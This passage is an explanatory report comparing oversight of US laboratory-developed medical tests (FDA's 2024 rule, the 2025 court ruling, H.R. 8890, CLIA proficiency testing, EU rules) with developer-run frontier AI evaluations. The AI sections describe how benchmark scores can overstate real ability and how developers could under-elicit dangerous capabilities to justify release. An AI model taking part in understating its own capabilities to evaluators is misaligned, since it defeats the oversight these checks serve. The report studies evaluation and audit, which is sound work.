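# Developers' own test results and independent verification: lab-developed medical tests and frontier AI evaluations

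## What do a laboratory's own medical test and an AI company's own evaluation have in common?

A laboratory-developed test (LDT) is a medical test that a single clinical laboratory designs, makes and uses itself. The laboratory receives a sample of blood or tissue, analyses it and charges for the result. In the United States, most LDTs have come into use without a regulator first reviewing the evidence that they work. Similarly, the companies that build the most capable AI models choose the tests for their own models, run them and publish the scores. Customers, investors and governments rely on those scores much as doctors rely on laboratory results, and like doctors they usually have no practical way to check them.

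### Test kits and laboratory-developed tests

An in vitro diagnostic (IVD) is a test of a specimen taken from the body. *Regulation of Clinical Tests*, a 2017 Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, describes two ways an IVD can reach patients. A manufacturer can develop a test kit, such as a pregnancy or blood-glucose test, and sell it to many laboratories or to the public. Or a laboratory can develop a test and run it only in-house. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products in the US, treats kits as medical devices, and the maker of a moderate- or high-risk kit generally has to submit evidence to the agency before selling it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)* (2025), the FDA chose for decades not to enforce those requirements on laboratory-developed tests, a policy known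 as enforcement discretion, and in March 2025 a federal court ruled that the tests are not devices.

Laboratory-developed tests include common tests as well as specialized ones. NIH's *Regulatory Knowledge Guide for Laboratory Developed Tests*, which the US National Institutes of Health wrote for inventors of new tests, lists vitamin D, flu and drug tests among its examples, alongside tests for rare diseases. To meet the FDA's definition, a single laboratory must do everything, from designing the test to performing it. The definition therefore excludes a test that a university research laboratory designs and the hospital's clinical laboratory on the same campus performs, as well as a test that one laboratory licenses to another. Many laboratories that had no part in designing a test kit will run it, and some of them may notice if it performs badly. Laboratory-developed tests lack this check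 because only the laboratory that designed them runs them.

Laboratories have good reasons to work this way. They often write their own tests for new strains of a virus or for cancer genetics, where the science moves quickly. Experts in the laboratory journal article *LDTs in Flux* argue that these tests are essential and already meet strong standards. They can cite the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), under which the US government certifies and inspects clinical laboratories. So even a test that no regulator reviewed before use comes from a laboratory that the government oversees.

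### Three kinds of validity

A test can "work" in several senses. The National Academies' *Genetic Test Assessment* distinguishes three of them for genetic tests, but the distinctions also apply to other tests.

- **Analytical validity** is a test's ability to detect, accurately and reliably, the substance or gene variant it looks for.
- **Clinical validity** is its ability to identify or predict the disease or condition of interest.
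- **Clinical utility** is evidence that using the test measurably improves patients' outcomes and adds something to decisions about their care, compared with managing without it.

Prenatal screening shows the difference between analytical and clinical validity. Laboratories examine fragments of fetal DNA in a pregnant woman's blood for signs of a chromosomal abnormality. The FDA's *Genetic Non-Invasive Prenatal Screening Tests May Have False Results* (2022) explains that a test may correctly detect an abnormality that is present in the placenta but not in the fetus. An accurate measurement then leads to a wrong conclusion about the child. Even a test that predicts a disease accurately can lack utility, if the result gives the doctor nothing different to do.

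Clinical validity also depends on who takes the test, and this is where an honest number can mislead badly. Suppose a test has 99% sensitivity, so that it flags 99 of every 100 people who have a condition, and 99% specificity, so that it clears 99 of every 100 people who do not. Suppose also that 1 person in 1,000 has the condition. If 100,000 people take the test, the results on average look like this:

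| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive result | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| Negative result | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,098 people with a positive result, only 99 have the condition, which is about 9%. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV). The general formula, which appears in MSD Manuals' *Positive Predictive Value of a Test*, is:

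PPV = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

Prevalence here means the share of tested people who have the condition. With the numbers above, the formula gives 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.00999), or about 0.09. Healthy people outnumber affected people by 999 to 1, so even a 1% error rate among the healthy produces about ten false positives for each true positive.

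Positive results from the same test would be right far more often among people who are more likely to be ill. A University of Pittsburgh lecture gives the example of a slightly worse test, with 99% sensitivity and 95% specificity. When 20% of the people tested have the disease, 83% of positive results are right. The figure falls to about 17% when 1% have the disease, and to about 2% when 0.1% do.

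A laboratory could truthfully advertise the test in the table as 99% accurate, but a worthless test that came back negative for everybody would be 99.9% accurate in the same population. The FDA reported that many laboratories made similar claims about prenatal screening, describing their tests as "highly accurate" and as offering "peace of mind". In the studies it reviewed, negative results were right more than 99.9% of the time, and positive results for Down syndrome were right about 90% of the time. For much rarer disorders caused by a small missing piece of a chromosome, positive results were right only about 2% to 30% of the time, depending on the disorder. The agency knew of women who had ended pregnancies based on a screening result alone.

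### When a correct score is weak evidence about real work

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and the distinctions used for medical tests apply to benchmarks fairly well. One can ask whether the rule scores the answers correctly, whether a high score predicts good performance at the work the tasks represent, and whether people make better decisions with the score than without it.

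A benchmark score can be calculated correctly and still greatly overstate how well a model does real work. SWE-bench Verified gives models 500 problems from real open-source software projects and runs automated tests on the code changes they write. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a review of 296 AI-written changes by four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR adjusted the AI results for that strictness. After the adjustment, roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the automated tests would still have been rejected. The maintainers' reasons ranged from untidy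 code to damage elsewhere in the program, and in some cases the change did not fix the original problem.

A pass meant that the code passed the tests, not that a maintainer would accept it. Nothing here suggests that the grader miscounted. METR cautions that the models had one attempt, without the feedback a human programmer would normally get, and that better prompting might fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the size of the gap may well have changed.

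More recent evidence suggests that a gap remains. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do in their jobs. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two models at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. The tasks and the standard come from one organisation, so I would not infer a general failure rate from them. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain such gaps in ways that apply more generally. Benchmarks tend to contain tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train a model to the benchmark, as a school may teach to an exam.

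### Claims that sell and claims that permit release

A developer-run evaluation is a test that a company designs or carries out on its own model and then reports. In a typical example, OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of how well a model operates a computer, compared with 65.7% for the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about 47% less time per task. The post refers readers to Astra's system card for details of its cybersecurity safeguards and testing. A system card is the document in which a company reports a model's evaluations and safeguards at release, and it can include outsiders' findings as well as the company's own.

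AI companies use their own evaluations to make two kinds of claims. A capability claim is a statement that a model can do something useful, such as fix software or fill in forms. Such claims attract customers, so companies are tempted to overstate what the model can do. An incapability claim is a statement that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Companies use these claims to support releasing a model, so they are tempted to understate its abilities. Medical laboratories are mostly tempted only to make a test look better than it is.

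A company can raise or lower a model's score without inventing a number, because the score depends partly on how hard the testers try to bring out the model's best performance. This work is called elicitation. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 account by a UK government body that tests models, lists the main methods: better prompts, different settings, extra training for the task, software tools, and ways around the model's safeguards. Too little elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is. Elicitation can also produce too high a score if testers tune the model on the same tasks they later use to measure it, so the standard remedy is to use separate tasks for tuning and measurement. A company has a reason to keep working on elicitation when it wants a high score, and to stop early when it hopes for a low score on a dangerous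 task.

It is also harder to establish that a model can't do something than that it can, because one well-documented success demonstrates a capability, while repeated failures show only that particular testers didn't elicit it with the methods and time they had. In 2024 the AI Security Institute said it was still far from being able to claim that its own methods came close to getting as much out of a model as a motivated user could. Validity is a problem here as well. Testing directly whether a model can help cause a catastrophe would be dangerous, so evaluators use safer substitute tasks and then need separate evidence that performance on those tasks tracks the real danger.

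This sorting of claims is a little too neat, because a safety claim can also be good advertising. OpenAI, for example, reported that Astra caused fewer "misaligned outcomes" (roughly, harmful or unintended results) than any other frontier model in its comparison. An incentive to make a claim is a reason to check it, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that many developers invest substantially in safety. But it warns that a developer competes on capability, speed and market share while also judging whether its own model is too risky to release, which can put its safety staff under pressure to narrow their tests or approve a release too soon.

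### Evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues give separate meanings to "evaluation", "verification" and "audit", which people often use loosely for any outside check. They write about frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available.

Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification is narrower and determines whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. An example is checking a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to give assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate, that it meets the relevant standards, or both. Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI audits that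 would combine evaluation with verification. Third-party auditors would have secure access to information that the company does not publish.

To verify OpenAI's 72.6%, an outsider would establish whether Astra achieved that score under the conditions OpenAI described. An auditor could also search the company's records for unfavourable results it had left out. An outsider who wanted to evaluate Astra could ignore the figure and give the model new tasks. METR's study of software changes was an evaluation of this kind. It neither confirmed nor refuted any company's published score, and those scores could all be verified and still mislead buyers about what the models can do.

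The Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM), a professional society, told the FDA in 2025 that laboratory quality systems offer "instructive lessons for AI oversight", while noting that the two fields differ. It was writing about AI in medical devices, a much narrower subject than frontier models. Its recommendations included proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends a laboratory samples without telling it the correct results, then scores the laboratory's answers.

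The laboratory and the AI company each build a product, test it, report the results and profit if others believe them. Each also knows the most about its own testing, including the failed runs, the awkward cases and the settings it tried before choosing the ones it reported. Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting difficulty for AI: a company's statements draw on inside knowledge but lack the credibility of an independent source, while outsiders may be independent but lack the access they need to assess the risks. The practical question is what outsiders must be able to see, repeat and publish before others can reasonably rely on a developer's own results.

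## Why are most lab-developed tests not reviewed before use, and what reforms have been tried?

Most laboratory-developed tests went unreviewed for decades because the FDA maintained that it had the power to review them but chose not to use it. In 2024 the agency tried to phase out that policy, but laboratories challenged the attempt in court and won. Congress has considered several bills that would have settled who oversees the tests, but has passed none of them.

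### How the gap arose

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 gave the FDA a full system for regulating medical devices, with classes based on risk, review of some products before sale and duties that continue afterwards. According to Papagiannopoulos's *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a legal review of the 2025 case, hospital laboratories at the time typically made their own tests in small volumes for their own use, and specialists performed them by hand. The FDA did not enforce its device rules for most of these tests, though it had not formally found that they were safe to leave unreviewed. This enforcement discretion "developed as a matter of practice", according to the agency's final rule, *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024).

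The FDA told the court that it had continuously claimed authority over the tests since 1977, but the court found no such claim before 1992, when a draft policy guide suggested that the FDA might have this authority. Laboratories objected, and the FDA dropped the draft, assuring them that it did not intend to "routinely exercise its authority over home-brew tests". It repeated the claim in 1996 and 1997, in rulemaking on analyte-specific reagents, which are ingredients such as antibodies and DNA probes that laboratories buy to build their tests. Each time, it still left most of the tests themselves alone.

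Meanwhile, Congress had passed a second law, CLIA. *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing* (Sundling, 2026) traces it to negligent and harmful laboratory practices in the 1970s and 1980s, with missed diagnoses on Pap tests a major concern. CLIA gave the job of certifying laboratories to what is now the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes. CLIA's rules cover a laboratory's staff, quality controls and procedures.

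CLIA requires evidence about individual tests. According to *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026), a summary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, a laboratory that introduces an unmodified FDA-cleared kit has to verify the kit's performance specifications, such as accuracy and sensitivity. A laboratory that develops its own test, or modifies a cleared one, has to establish those specifications itself. But it doesn't have to send the evidence to CMS and wait for approval, so it can start testing patients before an inspector sees any of it.

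### Fourteen years of attempts

The policy did not change as the tests did. Laboratories adopted automated instruments, genetic sequencing and complex software, and large central laboratories began selling tests across the country. Some companies also offered tests as laboratory-developed that did not meet the FDA's single-laboratory definition. The agency said it had never meant its policy to cover those tests.

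In June 2010 the FDA announced that it was reconsidering enforcement discretion, and in 2014 it issued draft guidance that would have phased in regulation over nine years. In 2016 the House Appropriations Committee told the agency to stop work on the guidance and help Congress write a law instead. The FDA agreed in a January 2017 discussion paper not to finalize the guidance for the time being, so that Congress could work on a law. In 2020 the top lawyers at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, wrote a memorandum that questioned the agency's authority over the tests and described them as "clinical laboratory services" rather than goods.

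The main legislative proposal was the VALID Act (Verifying Accurate, Leading-edge IVCT Development). It would have brought laboratories' own tests under FDA oversight through a new legal category, the in vitro clinical test (IVCT). The advantage of a new category was that nobody would have had to decide whether a laboratory's test was a "device" under the older law. A competing bill, the VITAL Act, would have left oversight with CMS. The VALID Act came closest to passing in December 2022, but congressional negotiators left it out of a year-end spending law. Neither bill passed in any session.

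### The 2024 rule and its exceptions

Without a new law, the FDA relied on the existing one. On May 6, 2024, it added the words "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to its definition of in vitro diagnostic products, which the regulation already classed as devices. In the agency's view, this only made explicit what the statute had meant since 1976. The important change was the accompanying plan to end enforcement discretion.

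The plan would have taken four years. Laboratories would have had to start reporting problems, registering tests and meeting labelling rules in the first two years, and the FDA would have enforced premarket review in the third and fourth. The first of five stages was due in May 2025, according to McCarter & English's *Texas District Court Vacates FDA's Final Rule Expanding Oversight to Laboratory Tests* (2025). The FDA estimated that the rule would affect 79,114 existing tests at 1,181 laboratories, and about 10,000 new tests each year.

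It also made exceptions, which lifted some or all of the requirements for several groups of tests:

- tests already on the market, as long as laboratories changed them only in limited ways
- tests that New York State's laboratory programme had approved
- tests that a laboratory within a healthcare system made and performed there to meet a need that no available test met
- "1976-Type" tests, meaning simple manual tests like those that hospital laboratories ran when the device law passed.

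The first exception exempted existing tests from premarket review, so even in full force, the rule would have left most of the tests then in use without an FDA review of their evidence. Premarket review would have applied mainly to new tests and to old ones that laboratories changed substantially.

The exceptions were also a form of enforcement discretion. They did not bind the FDA, which reserved the right to update them as circumstances changed. A laboratory that relied on one would still have depended on the FDA continuing to choose not to enforce the law against it. The court later counted this kind of dependence against the agency.

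### Is a laboratory test a device or a service?

The American Clinical Laboratory Association (ACLA), a trade association whose members include the large commercial laboratories Quest Diagnostics and Labcorp, sued on May 29, 2024. The Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP), a professional society, filed its own case in August, and the two cases were consolidated in the Eastern District of Texas. Judge Sean Jordan ruled for the laboratories on March 31, 2025.

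The case depended on whether lab-developed tests met the statute's definition of a device, which covers "an instrument, apparatus, implement, machine, contrivance, implant, in vitro reagent", and other similar or related articles and their components. The laboratories argued that their tests are professional services, which trained people perform for a particular doctor and patient. The FDA answered that a test consists of reagents, instruments and other articles that work together to produce a result. It argued that this combination, which it called a test system, was a device no matter who assembled it or how they charged for it.

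Jordan agreed with the laboratories about the text. He reasoned that every item on the list is a physical object, and that courts have long read "article" to mean a material thing too. A COVID-19 test kit is a set of objects that a company packages and sells, while a laboratory temporarily brings various tools together to deliver a service. He compared the laboratory to a radiologist, whose reading of an X-ray is not a device even though the X-ray machine is. A heart operation also doesn't become a device because the surgeon uses instruments and sutures. If the FDA were right, he thought, nearly every medical procedure would count as making a device.

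The comparison helps laboratories less than it seems to. The machine that makes a radiologist's image is a regulated product, and the reagents and instruments in a laboratory's own test may be too. But the patient's doctor needs to know whether this particular combination of reagents and instruments detects the disease. That depends on the test's design, which the FDA wanted to review. The court said that such a review might be desirable, but that the device law did not provide for it.

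Jordan also relied on the order in which Congress passed its laws. It enacted the main food and drug statute in 1938, a first law on clinical laboratories in 1967, the device amendments in 1976 and CLIA in 1988. He concluded that Congress saw safe devices and accurate laboratory testing as separate problems with separate solutions. If the 1976 law had already put laboratories' tests under the FDA, he reasoned, the 1988 law would have been "largely, if not entirely, pointless".

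The FDA reasonably replied that the two laws complement each other, because CLIA covers how proficiently laboratories perform tests, while device law covers how tests are designed and whether their results are clinically valid. A laboratory can carefully perform a badly designed test. The FDA may well have been right that CLIA leaves this gap and the court right that Congress never authorized the agency to fill it, since the ruling settles only the question of authority.

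The FDA's history also weakened its case. Violating the device law can be a crime. Jordan wrote that, on the FDA's theory, the whole laboratory sector "has been breaking the law for nearly fifty years", protected only by a policy that the agency could revoke at any time. He thought it implausible that Congress had intended this.

The court decided the case on the statute's text, so it did not rule on the laboratories' claim that the rule was arbitrary. It also did not apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance, although Jordan said the doctrine was relevant. Jordan defined the services at issue as tests that professionals develop, validate and perform within a single laboratory. As Papagiannopoulos points out, he did not explain what would happen if more than one organisation had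 developed the test, which leaves some uncertainty for businesses.

### What the FDA can still regulate

The court vacated the rule nationwide, and the government did not appeal, so no higher court has ruled on the question. On September 19, 2025, the FDA removed the ten words the rule had added to its regulations. It did not ask for public comment. In *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025), the FDA called the change "ministerial in nature" because the court had already vacated the rule.

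The FDA still has authority over many products that laboratories buy. Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA*, a law firm's analysis, lists test components, kits that companies distribute and some software. For example, a supplier that labels a reagent "research use only" may not promote it for diagnosing patients. Software that interprets medical information for clinical use can itself be a device, even if the laboratory test it supports is not. This could matter more as tests come to depend on algorithms, for instance to turn gene measurements into a risk score.

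The agency can apply these powers more easily to parts of a test than to the whole test, and it has used them sparingly since the ruling. Arnold & Porter expects it to concentrate on components that clearly fall within its authority, or on serious threats to public health such as missed diagnoses of life-threatening conditions. New York State also reviews many tests before use, and some Medicare contractors review evidence before they agree to pay. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, can examine a laboratory's claims.

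### A bill that would have laboratories apply the standard themselves

On May 19, 2026, Representative Neal Dunn of Florida introduced the *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act of 2026* (H.R. 8890), or Enhancing CLIA Act. The bill would write into law the court's conclusion that laboratory-developed tests are not devices, and would put them under an expanded CLIA. It would also widen the definition to include tests shared among laboratories with the same corporate parent, which the FDA's single-laboratory definition excludes. Tests whose protocols a company sells to unrelated laboratories would still fall outside the definition.

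Under the bill, starting two years after enactment, a laboratory could perform its own test only if the test had "a reasonable assurance of analytical and clinical validity". The laboratory itself would decide whether its test met this standard. For analytical validity, it would set performance specifications such as accuracy and precision. For clinical validity, it would need documented evidence that the test reliably achieves its stated purpose. The bill lists ten kinds of acceptable evidence, from clinical validation studies to case histories, and allows others. One kind may be enough. The bill sets no minimum number of patients and doesn't require comparison with an established test. The standard does not include clinical utility.

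A laboratory could seek outside confirmation, called a "supplemental affirmation", from an HHS-approved third party. The FDA would automatically be one of these reviewers, but it would have to apply the bill's standard instead of its own device requirements. Approval from New York State would count as an affirmation, as would a favourable technical review under MolDX, a programme that assesses molecular tests for Medicare. A reviewer would have 60 days to decide, with extra time if the laboratory could fix a problem.

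Affirmation would be voluntary, but laboratories would have commercial reasons to seek it. Medicare would treat it as equivalent to FDA approval or clearance in its national coverage decisions. If a drug's approval requires a diagnostic test, a laboratory-developed test could serve as that test only if it had an affirmation. These incentives may lead laboratories to submit many tests with large markets, but they would be weaker for tests that a laboratory doubts would pass.

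The bill gives the laboratory considerable protection. The laboratory would choose the reviewer, and after a refusal it could apply again at any time, to the same reviewer or a different one. A reviewer would have to alert HHS only in more serious cases, such as false claims or probable serious harm to health, unless the laboratory stopped offering the test within ten days. The bill does not require anyone to tell the government about an ordinary refusal. Performing a test that fails the standard would be illegal, but HHS might not know that a reviewer had rejected it. Anyone designing outside checks for AI companies must also decide who picks the reviewer and who is told about a failure.

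An affirmation would also be hard to undo. It would not expire unless HHS withdrew the reviewer's approval. HHS could order a laboratory to stop performing an unaffirmed test that fell short of the standard. Under the same procedure, it could act against an affirmed test only if the laboratory promoted the test for a purpose the affirmation did not support and the test failed the standard for that purpose. HHS therefore could not use this procedure against an affirmed test just because new evidence showed that it performed badly for the purpose its affirmation supported.

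The procedure would be slow even where it applied. HHS would first need "credible and verifiable information" that pointed to specific scientific concerns. The laboratory would have 45 days to respond, and HHS another 45 to review the response. If the problem looked fixable, the laboratory could have 60 days to resolve it and HHS 30 more to decide. The laboratory would have to stop testing only at the end of this process, after up to about six months, and would then need a third-party affirmation before restarting.

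### What the public would learn

There is no complete national list of laboratory-developed tests, so the House bill's database could be its most useful part. Laboratories would submit each test's name, purpose and specimen type, a summary of its performance specifications, and whether an outside reviewer had affirmed it. They would generally have to do this within 30 days after first using a new test on patients. Even so, researchers could see which tests exist and compare what laboratories claim for them.

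A new test without an affirmation would also need a brief summary of the evidence for its clinical validity. Tests already in use when the requirements began, which are the tests patients receive now, would not need one. The database would have a public interface that "may include" laboratories' submissions and error reports, but the bill does not guarantee their publication, and it protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

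Laboratories would have five days to report an inaccurate result that appeared to have caused a death or that posed an imminent threat to public health. They would report other serious harm quarterly. A weakness is that both duties would begin only when the laboratory learned of the error. A patient who receives a false negative may find out about the disease months later from a different hospital, which has no particular reason to tell the first laboratory. Error reports would therefore be more useful as warnings than as a measure of how often a test is wrong.

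The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce and Ways and Means committees on the day Dunn introduced it. In the summer, Arnold & Porter was watching for more cosponsors, committee consideration and a companion bill in the Senate, and warned that time to pass legislation before the November elections was running short. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

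### The 2026 review of CLIA

CMS can change the CLIA regulations without a new statute. The regulations took effect in 1992, and many of their technical standards have hardly changed since. On July 16, 2026, CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a request for information on how to update them, with comments due by September 14. They did so without the expert committee that used to advise on CLIA, which HHS dissolved in 2025.

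Several of the questions concern self-validation. The agencies asked what difficulties laboratories have in establishing performance specifications for their own tests, and which characteristics of newer methods the rules do not yet address. Epstein Becker Green report that clinical validity was among the examples, which is consistent with the FDA's argument in court that CLIA has gaps. The agencies also asked how laboratories check AI tools that interpret results, and whether CLIA should cover facilities that only analyse data. CLIA generally does not cover such facilities now, but H.R. 8890 would extend it to those that handle laboratory data that identify a patient.

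Professional societies responded with familiar positions. ADLM (2026) recommended that AI tools meet the same validation and monitoring standards as traditional laboratory testing. AMP (2026), which had sued the FDA, agreed that laboratories should use only clinically and analytically valid tests. But it argued that CLIA, accreditation and professional certification already make testing safe and effective, and it stressed that laboratories need to innovate quickly.

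ADLM's *Lab Advocate* noted that the request proposes no specific changes, and forecasts of what will follow differ. Epstein Becker Green thinks formal rulemaking within one to three years is possible, if not likely, and could bring stronger regulation of laboratory-developed tests. Sundling, a pathologist, reports that the American Society for Clinical Pathology expects CMS to propose deregulation. She urged readers to ask the agency to keep and strengthen the existing rules.

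### The European exemption

European Union law starts from the position that the American court rejected. Under Regulation 2017/746, the EU's law on in vitro diagnostics, a test that a hospital makes for its own patients is a device. Article 5(5) exempts it from most of the regulation, but only if the health institution meets a set of conditions. These include the following:

- The institution may not transfer the test to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
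- It must work under an appropriate quality management system, and its laboratory must comply with ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, or with applicable national rules.
- It must justify in its records why no equivalent test on the market meets its patients' specific needs at the appropriate level of performance.
- It must publish a declaration that identifies the test and confirms that it meets the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, with reasons for any that it does not fully meet.
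- It must review experience from clinical use and correct problems.

As in the United States, a qualifying laboratory doesn't need a regulator's approval before it begins. But it must justify having its own test and publish a statement about the test under its own name. National authorities can demand information, inspect the institution and restrict particular types of test. The FDA's 2024 exception for unmet needs was based on a similar idea, that laboratories should have more freedom when no suitable test is on the market for patients. H.R. 8890 has no such condition, so a laboratory could offer its own version of a test even if an FDA-cleared kit served the same purpose.

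The European rule is currently weaker than written because laboratories do not yet have to justify why a commercial test would not meet their needs. Most of the rule's conditions have applied since May 2024, but EU legislators postponed this one to May 2028 and then, through Regulation 2024/1860, to December 31, 2030. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a wider revision of the EU's device laws that would further loosen the conditions for in-house tests.

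## How do outsiders check a laboratory's tests?

Outsiders regularly check whether an American laboratory measures accurately. They check much less often whether the measurement correctly indicates a disease, and no general federal rule requires anyone outside the laboratory to do so for a laboratory-developed test. The main checks are:

| Check | Who does it, and when | What they examine | What it covers |
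|---|---|---|---|
| CLIA inspection | Government inspectors, usually every two years | Records, staff and procedures | Analytical validity |
| Private accreditation | A nonprofit body that CMS approves, in place of routine government inspection | The same, plus anything the accreditor adds | Analytical validity, and sometimes clinical validity |
| Proficiency testing | An approved programme, usually three times a year | The laboratory's answers on samples | Analytical validity, for listed tests only |
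| New York State review | State reviewers, before use | Evidence for the individual test | Analytical and clinical validity |
| MolDX | Medicare contractors, before they agree to pay | Evidence for the individual test | Clinical validity and clinical utility |
| FDA premarket review | The FDA, before a company sells a kit | The maker's studies and production controls | Analytical and clinical validity, for the stated use |

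### Inspection and accreditation

The CLIA rules, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR, *Laboratory Requirements*), list the performance specifications that a laboratory must establish for its own test: accuracy, precision (how closely repeated measurements agree), the smallest amount the test can detect, the substances that interfere with it, the range over which results are reliable, and the normal values. The list does not include clinical validity. Laboratories do not have to establish these specifications for tests they were using before April 24, 2003.

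Inspectors come from CMS or from a body acting for it, often a state health agency. They can copy any records they need, interview staff, and watch the work from the arrival of a specimen to the final report. They can also require the laboratory to test samples during the visit. A laboratory that refuses an inspection risks losing its certificate and its Medicare payments. The rules do not specify how many validation files an inspector must read.

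A laboratory can choose a private accreditor instead. CMS approves accreditors for up to six years at a time if their requirements as a whole are at least as strict as CLIA's. Some accreditors require more than CLIA does. Genzen, of the nonprofit ARUP Laboratories, notes in *LDTs in Flux* that the College of American Pathologists has a checklist item on clinical validity and requires laboratories to keep a list of the tests they developed. Whether an inspector asks about clinical validity can therefore depend on which body the laboratory chose. In its September comments to CMS, the Association for Molecular Pathology (2026) asked the agency to close this gap by explicitly requiring laboratories to establish clinical validity. The association's members run many of the tests that the requirement would affect.

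CMS checks the accreditors by reinspecting a sample of their laboratories. It then calculates a "rate of disparity", the share of these inspections that find a serious deficiency the accreditor probably should have caught. A rate of 20% or more triggers a review, which can end with the accreditor losing its approval.

The regulations illustrate the calculation with 200 reinspections. Inspectors find serious deficiencies at 60 laboratories, and the accreditor had reported comparable problems at only 22 of them. The 38 laboratories it missed are 19% of all those reinspected, just under the 20% trigger, but 63% of those with serious deficiencies. The rate is low because the calculation includes the 140 laboratories without serious deficiencies. CMS can still open a review below 20% if it sees widespread problems, but the automatic trigger is a weak test of whether an accreditor finds bad laboratories.

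### How proficiency testing works

Proficiency testing gives more direct evidence, because an outside body compares the laboratory's answers with ones it considers correct. The government updated the rules for this testing in the Federal Register's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022). At the time of the proposal, more than 36,000 laboratories had enrolled in an approved programme, according to the American Hospital Association's *CMS and CDC Rule would update proficiency testing requirements for CLIA laboratories*. The laboratory picks its programme, which must be run by a nonprofit organisation or a government agency, and has to stay with it for at least a year.

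For most tests, the eCFR's *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty* requires a programme to send at least five samples per round and run at least three rounds a year. The samples are only partly blinded, because the laboratory knows they come from the programme but doesn't know the answers. In microbiology, for example, the programme varies the organisms it sends, so a laboratory can't repeat last year's answers.

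For a yes-or-no test, the correct answer is usually the one given by at least 80% of a group of ten or more reference laboratories, or by at least 80% of all participants. For a numerical test, the programme sets a target value and accepts results within a fixed distance of it. The limit for total cholesterol is 10%, so if the target is 200 milligrams per decilitre, any result from 180 to 220 counts as correct. The target is often the average of the participants' own results, after the programme removes extreme values.

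Grading laboratories by whether they agree with each other is practical, since somebody has to decide what is in the sample, but if most laboratories share the same error, they can all pass. When too few laboratories agree, the programme may leave the sample ungraded, so some of the hardest samples don't count. A laboratory must then verify its own accuracy for that test.

The pass mark is 80% (four correct answers out of five) for most tests and 100% for blood-group typing, where a mistake can make a transfusion fatal. For Pap smears, programmes test each person who reads the slides, on site and at least once a year. The reader has two hours to examine ten slides and must score at least 90%. Someone who fails three times in a row must stop reading slides until they complete at least 35 hours of further education and pass another test.

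### How much a pass proves

Suppose a laboratory gets each sample right with probability p, and its errors are independent of one another. It passes a five-sample round if it gets all five right or exactly four right:

P(pass) = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p)

A laboratory that is right 90% of the time has about a 92% chance of passing (0.590 for getting all five samples right, plus 0.328 for getting exactly four right). One that is right only 70% of the time still has about a 53% chance (0.168 + 0.360), so a single pass is weak evidence that a laboratory is good.

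Repeated rounds help considerably. Under the eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty*, a laboratory's performance is "unsuccessful" if it fails two rounds in a row or two out of three. If f is the chance of failing one round, the chance of at least two failures in a year of three rounds is 3f²(1 − f) + f³. The table gives the result for three laboratories, and extends the calculation to two years:

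| Samples the laboratory gets right | Passes a given round | "Unsuccessful" within one year | "Unsuccessful" within two years |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 92% | 2% | 5% |
| 80% | 74% | 17% | 37% |
| 70% | 53% | 46% | 76% |

After two years, the system has probably caught the worst of these laboratories, though there is about a 24% chance that it hasn't. It has probably left the best one alone. These figures are too pessimistic because they assume that nobody fixes anything in the meantime, when a laboratory must correct the problem and document the fix after any failed round. Real errors also tend to cluster. A bad batch of chemicals could spoil all five samples at once, which would make that fault easy to catch.

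Proficiency testing is much worse at finding small error rates. Even if a laboratory gets all 15 of a year's samples right, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A laboratory with a 1% error rate would get all 15 right about 86% of the time, and that error rate can make most positive results false when a condition is rare.

### What repeated failure costs

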